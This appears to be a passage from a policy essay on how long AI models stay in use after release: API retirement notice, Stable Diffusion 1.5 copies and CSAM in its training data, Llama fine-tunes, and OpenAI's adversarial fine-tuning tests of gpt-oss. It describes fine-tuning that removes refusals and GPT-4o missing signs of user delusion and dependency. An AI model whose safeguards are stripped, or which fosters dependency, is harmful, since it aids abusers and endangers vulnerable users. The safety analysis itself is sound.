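OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from the API, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. It can retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for any publicly released model. These promises are for developers, who need time to test a replacement and change their software. They did not cover ChatGPT's users, who got no warning in August 2025 and 15 days' notice in January 2026.

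OpenAI describes six months as the minimum notice for models of this kind, but it announced the end of the last two main GPT-4o snapshots on 14 October 2026 only three months ahead. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI gives no reason on its list for the shorter notice.

When a provider has to retire a model to fix a fault, the notice period adds to the time the fix takes. Suppose a provider reviews a hosted model every three months. If it can fix a fault by restoring last week's version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, each assessment has to stay valid for little more than three months. If it has to retire the model and gives six months' notice, the assessment has to stay valid for nine months. With Anthropic's 60 days' notice, it has to stay valid for about five months.

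OpenAI's policy allows it to withdraw a model sooner when "safety or compliance concerns" require it. In August 2026, OpenAI also promised in its list to give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases. The exception is valuable because it means a dangerous model need not stay online for the full six-month notice period. But OpenAI doesn't define what counts as a safety concern, and it gave the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o the full six months while families were suing over the model. It may have judged the snapshot safe enough for developers' uses, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI hasn't explained how it decides.

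### Control that a provider hesitates to use

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from hundreds of millions of people in a day. It then restored the model for paying customers, within days of admitting that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion and dependency in users. O'Brien and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that companies would hesitate to withdraw models that customers had built into products. With GPT-4o, the customers who made withdrawal difficult were individuals, many of whom were attached to the model itself.

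A provider could reasonably hesitate to withdraw a model. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said some users could grieve for the model as they would for a close friend, because they were losing a source of support they relied on. A sudden shutdown could also be dangerous for them. This risk supports withdrawing a model in stages, with help for the people who depend on it most. It gives less support to restoring the model with no end date, because people who keep using it may become more attached and be hurt more by a later withdrawal.

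A provider also has a financial reason to delay withdrawing a model. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and Altman tied the model's future to how many people used it. Usage is a poor guide to when a model with this fault should be withdrawn, because part of the fault is that it makes people want to come back.

A provider that plans only a few months ahead is relying on itself to act later. It should therefore plan around how long it will let a correction take when customers object, which may be far longer than its engineers need. It could shorten that time by deciding before release what evidence would justify using the safety exception and how it would support users who lose the model.

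Without such a decision, the advantage of hosting can disappear. OpenAI will have taken 17 months to withdraw GPT-4o's main snapshots. If a provider took that long and reviewed its models every three months, each assessment would have to hold for 20 months. GPT-5 will have spent only 16 months in the API. For a model with a life that short, the assessment made at release would have to cover its entire use, just as it would if the developer had published the weights.

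## Stable Diffusion 1.5: an image model that outlived its removal

Runway, a New York company that makes AI tools for images and video, released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. The model generates pictures from written descriptions, and Runway put its weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Runway thereby gave up the ability to switch the model off, which OpenAI always had with GPT-4o, even when it was slow to use it. When Runway deleted the Hugging Face listing 22 months later, the model stayed available from other accounts and sites.

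### From release to removal

Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser developed the model, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. In Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which accompanies the weights, Rombach and Esser wrote that they intended the model for research only. They also warned that the training data included adult material, which made the model unfit for products without further safeguards.

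Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on images from LAION-5B, a huge index of links to captioned images online. In June 2023, eight months after the model's release, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, reported that people were already using open image models to make child sexual abuse material. That December, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) showed that the dataset also contained such material. Thiel compared LAION-5B with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and found many hundreds of matches. Outside organisations then confirmed many more.

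Thiel's count covers the whole dataset, so it does not show how many of the images reached this model. The last stage of training used a filtered selection of pictures, but it started from the weights of earlier versions, the first of which was trained on the English-language part of the dataset with much less filtering.

The non-profit behind LAION-5B withdrew it immediately. Eight months later it released a cleaned version, having deleted more than 2,000 links with help from Stanford and anti-abuse groups in Canada and the UK, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Developers can train safer models on the cleaned data, but it does not change models already trained on the old data. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw those "tainted models" from distribution.

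Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION's announcement. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, had found more than six million downloads of it in the previous month. That made it the most popular image generator on the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Automatic downloads inflate such figures, but the model was clearly not obsolete.

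Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it no longer actively maintained. The model was still being downloaded millions of times a month. In IEEE Spectrum, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-author suggested that Runway was responding to questions they had sent it about the model a few days earlier. Both explanations may be partly right.

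When Runway deprecated Stable Diffusion 1.5, it only took down a web page. Everyone who already had the weights could keep using them, unlike users of a hosted model that is retired.

### Copies under other names

Other accounts on Hugging Face soon offered the same files. One of these mirrors was still online in August 2026, with a notice that it had no connection with Runway and sample code that fetched the model from yet another account. People were also still making new derivatives. One page that month offered a version converted from a re-uploaded copy for use with a different software library.

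The best evidence of how much people used the copies comes from Longpre and colleagues. They ranked models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of all downloads of models created in that year:

| Rank | Model | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (re-uploaded copy) | 2.4% |
| 3= | Text encoders for Flux, an image model | 1.2% |
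| 3= | Wan 2.1, a video model, repackaged | 1.2% |
| 5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 ("archive" copy) | 1.1% |

Together, the two copies had a larger share than DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of the period. They appear in the table only because Longpre and colleagues' one-year filter used upload dates, so the re-uploaded copies of a 2022 model counted as new.

Some downloads of the copies were probably automatic. Any program that fetched the model from Runway's page needed a new address after August 2024, and the copies supplied one. These data also can't show whether the removal reduced use, because they leave out Runway's deleted original. The six million monthly downloads can't serve as a baseline, because that figure counts repeated downloads by the same user and Longpre and colleagues' figures mostly do not. Their count stops in August 2025, and a year later Hugging Face showed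 no download figure for either the mirror or the conversion.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, never removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, and in August 2024 it was hosting the model along with hundreds of derivatives. A spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that Civitai did not know what data the model had been trained on and would take it down only if there was evidence of misuse. In April 2024, Civitai had signed child-safety principles that include limiting the distribution of models used to make abuse material.

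### What happened when Civitai did ban something

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models made to reproduce the likeness of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Most of the banned models depicted women, often celebrities, and people had used them to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of users organised to save the models, copying them from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. The reporter found more than 5,000 there by checking a list of deleted models that University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic had compiled.

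Many of these files were probably adapters, and some may have been made for models newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5. But they show what can happen when a host, not just a single account holder, tries to remove something.

Civitai had announced the ban in advance and given the original uploaders a short time before it deleted their files. When anyone can download a file, advance notice gives people time to copy it. Deleting files without warning would avoid this but would be unfair to people who had done nothing wrong. At least two of the re-uploaded models, for example, depicted Vladimir Putin and could have been used for satire.

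### The present scale of the harm

In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it taken down, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before (Internet Watch Foundation, *Harm without limits*, 2026). The charity identified 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

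The Internet Watch Foundation does not attribute this harm to Stable Diffusion 1.5. It mentions Stable Diffusion only as one example of a popular image generator, without specifying a version. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still images, so newer tools probably explain most of the growth in video. The figures count only what analysts found and assessed, and the total in circulation is unknown. AI-generated material remains a small part of the abuse imagery the charity handles.

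Older evidence does connect the model with sexual imagery more generally. Stanford researchers had described an early, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", and ABC News identified that version as the one Runway removed. Stability AI says it trained its later models on filtered data and gave them stronger safeguards. Those changes may have kept the older model in use, because people who want explicit images have a reason to keep the version with fewer restrictions. A better model may therefore do little to reduce the marginal risk of an old model if the new one is also safer.

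### Does removal from large hosts still help?

People who want to misuse a model may not be very determined or technically skilled. If the large sites refuse to carry it, these people have to find a copy elsewhere, judge whether the file is safe to open and get it working without the usual instructions, and some will give up. IEEE Spectrum therefore welcomed Runway's removal of the model as a success, even though it was still on Civitai. The magazine also argued for removal on grounds other than deterrence, saying that any use of a model trained on abuse images wrongs the children in them again, even if the new picture is harmless.

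Runway's removal of the model is a poor test of the argument about effort, because Hugging Face never banned it. A Hugging Face spokesperson said the company had not taken the model down, and the site kept hosting other people's copies, so most users only had to type a slightly different address.

The Civitai ban is a better test, and a casual visitor in mid-2025 would have had more trouble finding these files than before it. The re-uploaders gave the files generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity didn't find them, and users had to know about a separate index. 404 Media found 5,000 of the files, only about a tenth of those deleted. The proportion that survived may be much higher, since the reporter could find only copies that the archivists had listed, and people may hold others privately.

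Hosts could make removal more effective by checking uploads against the fingerprints of files they have already banned. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Civitai gives one to every file, and the Zurich researchers' list includes them. The check would catch exact copies even if they had been renamed, but not files altered even slightly or copies shared privately.

Removing models from hosting sites does least to stop the most serious offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation examined one dark-web forum in December 2025 and found 202 models on offer, some adapted to reproduce the likenesses of known victims. It says adapters are hard to eradicate because the files are small and work without any connection to the site they came from. Hugging Face and Civitai could remove every copy they host without affecting a forum like that.

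### What criminal law adds

A ban on possession can cover copies that no host controls. The UK passed one in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, three and a half years after Runway released the model. Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool "made or adapted for use for" creating child sexual abuse images commits an offence punishable by up to five years in prison. The Act provides a defence for people who had no reason to suspect what the tool was, and for those who were sent it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting service commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly once it found out.

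Ordinary copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 appear to fall outside this law because its developers did not make it to produce abuse images. In a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says the offence targets people who optimise models for that purpose and "will not criminalise AI developers". It says a new offence was needed because the fine-tuned models were legal in the UK, even though the images were not, and offenders were selling the models to one another at a considerable profit.

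The law therefore covers the most dangerous derivatives but not the original model. This is sensible, since millions of people have used the original for ordinary pictures. The law also gives hosts a reason to act on warnings, because once a charity or a journalist has told a company what is in a file called "Test model", the company can no longer truthfully say that it did not know.

The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the published text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the sections for all parts of the UK as "prospective". In October a government representative said the government had banned such models, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. The summary gives no starting date, so the representative may have meant only that the Act had passed.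 That month the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on separate new offences for tools that make fake intimate images. These offences could apply to some of the models that Civitai deleted, though perhaps not to one that reproduces a person's face and also has innocent uses.

Other countries are further behind. When the Internet Watch Foundation reviewed the law in March 2026, no US federal statute explicitly banned abuse-image generators. A US district court had ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, though not their production. The EU was still negotiating a directive that would criminalise the tools, and in October the charity was still urging it to act, in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*. Until these laws change, a model that is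 illegal to possess in Britain can be hosted in a country where it is legal.

### What an assessment in 2022 would have had to foresee

Runway lost control of the weights when it published them, so C was zero. The copies were among the most downloaded new uploads in the year to August 2025, 34 months after release, and at least one was still online at 46 months. An assessment made in October 2022 would have had to stay valid for at least nearly three years, and probably much longer.

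Developers could have discovered the model's worst problem, abuse images in its training data, without any forecasting. LAION-5B was public and tools for recognising known abuse images already existed, so a check before training could have found in 2022 much of what Thiel found at the end of 2023.

The misuse was only slightly harder to predict. Rombach and Esser published a list of misuses, which they took from another image model's card. The list covers impersonation, violence and disinformation. It mentions sexual content only in relation to people who might see it without consenting, and it does not mention children.

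An assessor would have had most trouble with the derivatives, because other people could train the model further after its release. Rombach and Esser noted that the original often drew faces badly and was not perfectly photorealistic, which in 2022 might have seemed to limit the harm it could do to real people. An assessment that relied on the original's trouble with faces would have been out of date long before Runway removed the model. By 2025, Civitai alone had tens of thousands of models built to reproduce particular people's likenesses.

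Releasing the model in stages would have helped only if the first stage had been long. If Runway had kept the model on its own servers for six months, it would have published the weights in April 2023, two months before the first warning from Stanford and Thorn and eight months before Thiel's report on the training data.

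## Meta's Llama: fine-tuned copies that continue after the original is superseded

People kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 available by re-uploading the same files, but an open model can also last in altered form, when people fine-tune it and keep using the result after the original is superseded. Llama, a family of open-weight language models that Meta has published since 2023, is a useful example because so many people have built on it. Meta released another open-weight model in August 2026 and planned more, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). That October it published Muse Spark Open, which Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) called the strongest American open model by a wide margin.

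### Why a correction does not reach a derivative

Suppose an accountancy firm wants a model that answers tax questions. It downloads Llama's weights and trains the model further on examples of good answers, which changes some or all of the weights. The firm saves the result as a new file and decides what to call the model, who may use it and when to delete it.

A fine-tuned copy consists of the base model's weights plus the changes the firm made. If Meta later finds a fault in the base weights and publishes a corrected version, the firm's copy keeps the fault unless the firm's own training happened to remove it. To benefit from the correction, the firm would have to repeat its training on the new weights and test the result again. An adapter is easier to move, because its file contains only the firm's changes and the software adds them to a base model at start-up. But the firm trained those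 changes to work with the original weights, and they may work less well with the corrected ones.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) shows that owners rarely make even a simple correction. The study covered 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, for example because their file format can run hidden code on a user's computer. These models had 419 fine-tunes. One flagged model, a small text classifier, had 24 fine-tunes, and only four had switched to a safer format. Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of the 24, so a user who looked only at those models' pages would have seen no warning. Another flagged model, medalpaca-7b, is a medical fine-tune of the original Llama, and people had made 32 further models from it.

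Owners can fix an unsafe file format by converting the file, without retraining the model. A fault in a model's behaviour is harder to find and more expensive to fix, so even fewer owners are likely to correct one.

### Falling traffic, continued building

Llama's recorded share of OpenRouter traffic had dropped to zero by August 2025, but developers kept building on it. Lambert and Brand found that its share of new derivatives on Hugging Face fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024, then levelled off. It was still 11% in February 2026, ten months after Meta released Llama 4.

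OpenRouter's figures cover only each month's top ten, and they leave out everyone who runs a model without OpenRouter. The accountancy firm would probably run its tax model on its own computers or a rented server, so its requests would never appear in the data, however many it made.

The derivative share counts new models, so it does not show whether anyone uses them or how many older ones are still running. Lambert and Brand included a derivative only if its page named a base model on their list and it had more than five downloads, which excludes anything a company keeps private. They also excluded copies that people had only converted to run on ordinary computers, because the most popular small models have so many such copies.

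Excluding converted copies makes sense when measuring which models developers build on, but a correction would have to reach those copies too. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in such conversions accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. A compressed copy of a small Llama model was among the ten most downloaded.

Llama's own download total also kept rising after its OpenRouter share reached zero. Lambert and Brand put it at 324 million in September 2025 and 476 million in March 2026. Automatic downloads account for some of the increase, and the researchers had stopped filtering out unusual spikes by then. Still, it would be surprising if so many downloads involved no real use.

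### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets developers record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. Many trees are broad and shallow, with most derivatives made directly from the base model, but some run to nearly 40 generations. A chain that long may include successive versions from the same developer. The trees omit any model whose developer did not record its parent.

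Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, asked how long a base model goes on gaining fine-tunes. They found that some, including models from Meta, were still gaining them after 12 months. To predict future growth, they borrowed a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers:

n(t) = e^(λ × Φ(x)) − 1, where x = (ln t − μ) / σ

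Here n(t) is the total number of fine-tunes t months after release, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other three values describe the base model: λ is its appeal compared with other models, μ is how soon interest peaks, and σ is how slowly interest fades.

The formula matched the growth of most models up to that point, but developers can't yet rely on it to predict how long people will keep building on a model. As t increases, Φ approaches 1 and the predicted total approaches e^λ − 1. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the researchers' value for λ is 17.2, which implies an eventual total of about 30 million fine-tunes, 16 times the number of models of every kind in Laufer and colleagues' collection. The formula did not fit Llama 3.1 or 3.2 at all, though both were less than a year old at the time.

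Derivatives also lose information about the original model. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of 320,065 derivatives had a different licence from their parent. Most of the changes were from restrictive company licences, such as Llama's, to licences with few conditions. A fine-tuner generally can't cancel Meta's conditions by listing another licence, but the next user may never learn about them. A parent's model card, which describes its uses and risks, is about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording that marks them as automatically generated.

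Even more licence restrictions disappear when developers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases, the project's licence dropped restrictions that the model's licence contained. Projects kept the special AI licences, which ban particular uses, only 0.4% of the time. These figures probably overstate actual breaches, because many projects may contain only code that downloads the model when it runs, and a developer may be free to license that code separately. But anyone who reads only the project's licence won't learn what the model's developer prohibited.

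### How often fine-tuning weakens safeguards

People can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely reduced safety. To learn how common this is, researchers need to test the fine-tuned models that people have published.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) measured how safely derivatives of a small Llama 3.2 model handled harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. It reports that eight models scored an average of 4.9 points lower than Meta's instruction-tuned version. However, one of the eight was the model from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, so it is not a fine-tune of the safer version. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Of the remaining seven, five scored less than six points below Meta's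 version, one scored 14 points below, and one scored six points above.

Four fine-tunes of a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no average loss of safety, but they refused far more harmless requests than the original did. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, including some whose makers had tried to weaken the safeguards, so their results can't be used to estimate a rate for all derivatives. But they suggest that the effect is common, usually modest and hard to predict for any one model.

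Fine-tuning can make a model less safe without its owner noticing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a speech model that became 53 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests on one test after harmless fine-tuning. Its score on a test of general reasoning fell by only five points, so an owner who checked only that the model still worked would have noticed little. Running one safety test may not be enough either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports experiments on 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, in which safety scores differed even between versions trained on the same data with the same settings but a different random starting point.

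### A military chatbot built on an old Llama

Some people make derivatives for purposes that the licence rules out. In June 2024, six researchers from three Chinese institutions published a paper about ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on an early Llama model. Two of the institutions belonged to the Chinese army's leading research body, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024). The researchers wanted the chatbot to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, they had fine-tuned it on 100,000 military conversations, but their paper did not specify exactly how the army would use it. Neither account gives evidence that it went into service.

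Meta said that military use broke its terms, but it had no way to withdraw the weights. Newer versions did not stop the project either, because the researchers did not need the latest model. Meta had released Llama 3 two months before the ChatBIT paper, and GZERO Media pointed out that it had reached Llama 3.2 by the time Reuters reported on the project that November. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT only because its makers described it in public, and an army that wanted to keep a similar model secret could choose not to publish.

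### Fine-tunes that end with their base model

The provider of a hosted model can shut down fine-tuned versions of it, because their weights stay on the provider's servers. OpenAI says customers can use a fine-tuned model only until OpenAI deprecates the base model. In April 2026, it gave six months' notice that it would shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and three smaller models on 23 October.

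A base model and its fine-tuned versions don't have to retire on the same date. OpenAI scheduled two of the smaller base models to retire on 28 September, 25 days before their fine-tuned versions. Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running for a year longer than the ordinary model. In both cases the provider can still decide when the fine-tuned versions stop, so C equals L for them as well as for the base model.

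Because of this control, customers lose their work when the provider retires the base model. Replacing that work will also become harder at OpenAI, which is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to train new models there. Some may manage with a newer model and careful instructions. Others may fine-tune an open-weight model instead, partly because nobody can retire it. If they do, OpenAI's decision to end the derivatives it controls will have helped create some that no provider controls.

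### What developers can owe for models they cannot see

Meta can't shut down Llama's derivatives, and it has no way of knowing about the private ones. One view is that it therefore has no duties regarding them. The person who fine-tunes a model chooses the training data and the purpose, and in some cases the law may treat that person as responsible for the result. Meta can't predict whether a particular fine-tune will be safer or more dangerous than the original. Stricter terms also wouldn't stop people who ignore the existing ones. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of advanced AI, because Chinese and American scientists work together closely (Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). If he is right, a duty on Meta might heavily burden open models without preventing much military use.

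The opposing view is that a developer can know derivatives will exist without seeing each one. Companies publish weights partly so that other people will adapt them, and research on fine-tuning shows what tends to go wrong. Laufer and colleagues found many derivatives through Hugging Face's public records, and Meta could do the same. Meta could reach most users without contacting every owner, since about 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads, according to earlier research cited in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). The same review describes developers who work intensively on a model when it comes out and then move to a newer one, so some owners may no longer be keeping track of their older models.

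Researchers have also proposed ways to pass corrections from a base model to its descendants. In *MGit*, Hao, Mendoza and colleagues (2023) built a system that records which models descend from which and can automatically update the descendants stored in it when the base changes. Han and Takahashi used Meta's own version of Llama to calculate a small safety patch that the owner of any fine-tune of that version can add without further training. On average, the patch raised the Llama models' safety scores by 8.5 points, more than they had lost, with little effect on their other abilities. But each owner has to install it, and the researchers did not test it against determined attackers. They also warn that publishing such a patch could help people who want to weaken safeguards.

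Giving Meta a limited duty for derivatives of its models seems more reasonable than giving it none. Although Meta can't guarantee that every derivative is safe, it can test a range of likely fine-tunes before release, publish the faults it finds later in a form that hosting sites can show on derivatives' pages, and offer patches while people are still building on the model. That duty should continue after Meta releases a successor. If a developer fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in February 2026 and used the result for three years, a fault in the original July 2024 release could remain in use until 2029.

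These measures work only if a model's owners want it to be safe. ChatBIT's makers had already ignored Meta's licence and had no obvious reason to install its patches. Meta could reduce the risk from derivatives like theirs only before it published the weights.

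## OpenAI's gpt-oss: assessing a release that cannot be undone

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, in two sizes on 5 August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company would not be able to add protections after the release, so it first tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger model by fine-tuning it.

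### Training the model to be dangerous

Developers had usually assessed open models by measuring how often they refused harmful requests, which covers only the version the developer publishes. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* examined the versions other people might make. It tested whether a capable attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability, as OpenAI's safety policy defines it, in biology or cybersecurity. It also examined whether the release would add much to the dangerous biological capabilities of existing open models. In biology, a model has High capability if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

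The researchers modified the model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a technically skilled group that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Then they trained one version on biology problems and web searching, and another on hacking puzzles like those used in security competitions. They did not publish either version.

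OpenAI compared the retrained versions of gpt-oss with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it led by one point. It was generally ahead of the open models, but at least one of them came close on most tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1. The cyber training made little difference, and that version still scored below o3. No model could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

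OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. The researchers judged the added risk small, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

The tests probably overstate how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because the researchers did not retrain those models in the same way. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, as METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, noted when it reviewed the method before the release. The judgement that a model was below High therefore depended heavily on the fourth test, which measures whether it can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating a newer hosted system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

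### How long the results hold

The published weights of gpt-oss-120b stay the same, but people can get more out of them as tools and data improve. OpenAI's researchers ran the model in fairly simple software and said a more elaborate set-up, such as one that divides a task among several copies, might make it more capable. They also had little specialist training data, and an attacker could try to train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

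How well a model can hack also depends on how much computing is spent running it. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could manage hacking tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and about 10.5 hours when given ten million. gpt-oss gained less from extra computing in OpenAI's test. OpenAI estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. So many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, but a well-funded group searching published code for flaws could afford them.

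A model can also use information that did not exist when its developer tested it. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. GLM-5.3 is much newer than gpt-oss, so this does not show that gpt-oss could do the same. But each new fix gives a sufficiently capable model a target that tests at release could not have included.

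OpenAI also limited which attackers it considered. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and then publishes the resulting model. OpenAI treated this as out of scope, although it is a fairly ordinary way for an open model to improve.

The test is good evidence of what a well-funded group could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025, and weaker evidence for each year after that. It is hard to say how much weaker, because researchers do not yet understand such later gains well, as Casper and colleagues point out. OpenAI could repeat the test on the same weights every year to learn more and warn the people who have to defend against the model. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

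### Does an overtaken model stop mattering?

OpenAI's finding that similar open models already existed suggests a way to avoid forecasting years ahead. The argument goes like this:

1. An open model adds little risk if people can already get similar ones.
2. Newer open models will soon surpass it.
3. Anyone who wants to cause harm will then use the newer models, so the risk added by the old one fades.
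4. Safety planning therefore has to cover only a short period, however long the copies last.

If this is right, safety planning for a model that stops mattering after six months needs to cover only those six months, even if people can still download the model in ten years.

Similar models existed when OpenAI released gpt-oss, but the basis for comparison changed during the assessment. SecureBio had used DeepSeek R1 as its open baseline. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found them competitive in biology with even the retrained gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, objects that OpenAI relied on "a moving target" and decided without external oversight. It also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. A developer's careful assessment can therefore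 depend on comparisons with models whose developers tested them much less.

The choice of baseline also affects the answer. OpenAI used o3 to represent what an attacker could already get by tricking a hosted model, but it can withdraw o3, unlike gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that test scores leave out other differences, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a risk that comparing scores would miss.

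The prediction that newer models will soon replace older ones has held up well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the best models within a year. But the prediction depends on other developers continuing to publish. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reported that Meta had delayed its largest open model and had suggested that it might keep later ones private. Meta has since returned to open releases, but the prediction could still fail if an open model proved so dangerous that other developers stopped publishing better ones. That model would then remain the best available to an attacker.

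Even when newer models do appear, some people keep using the old one, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A more serious problem is that the old model's marginal risk fades only because something at least as dangerous has become available. Let a₀ be the dangerous ability of the best open model today, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the amount that each record-setting release adds. After n such releases, the best open model has an ability of

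aₙ = a₀ + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Suppose the best model scores 60 on some scale, and a novice could build a weapon with the help of a model that scores 80. If five developers each release a model that scores four points higher than the last, the fifth model reaches 80, though each developer could truthfully say that it had added only a little.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, citing earlier work by Alaga and Chen. OpenAI's researchers gave the same warning about their own method and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. gpt-oss is now part of the baseline for later releases. Better tools also add to absolute risk because they make every model in circulation more useful to an attacker, though they may not make an old model more attractive than a new one, since they usually improve both.

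Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for deciding whether OpenAI should have withheld gpt-oss, because DeepSeek R1 and the others would have stayed online anyway. It is much less useful for deciding how long society has to guard against open models in general, and it does not help a developer justify releasing the first model to pass a dangerous threshold. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, and lighter checks for one well behind them. They agree that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm the model could cause later.

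### How long defenders have to prepare

Supporters of open release can reply that defences improve as well. Closed models usually gain a dangerous ability first. If defenders use those models to find and fix weaknesses, an open model that reaches the same level later will have fewer targets. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the delay as preparation time in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. These are some recent estimates of its length:

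| Source | Date of estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

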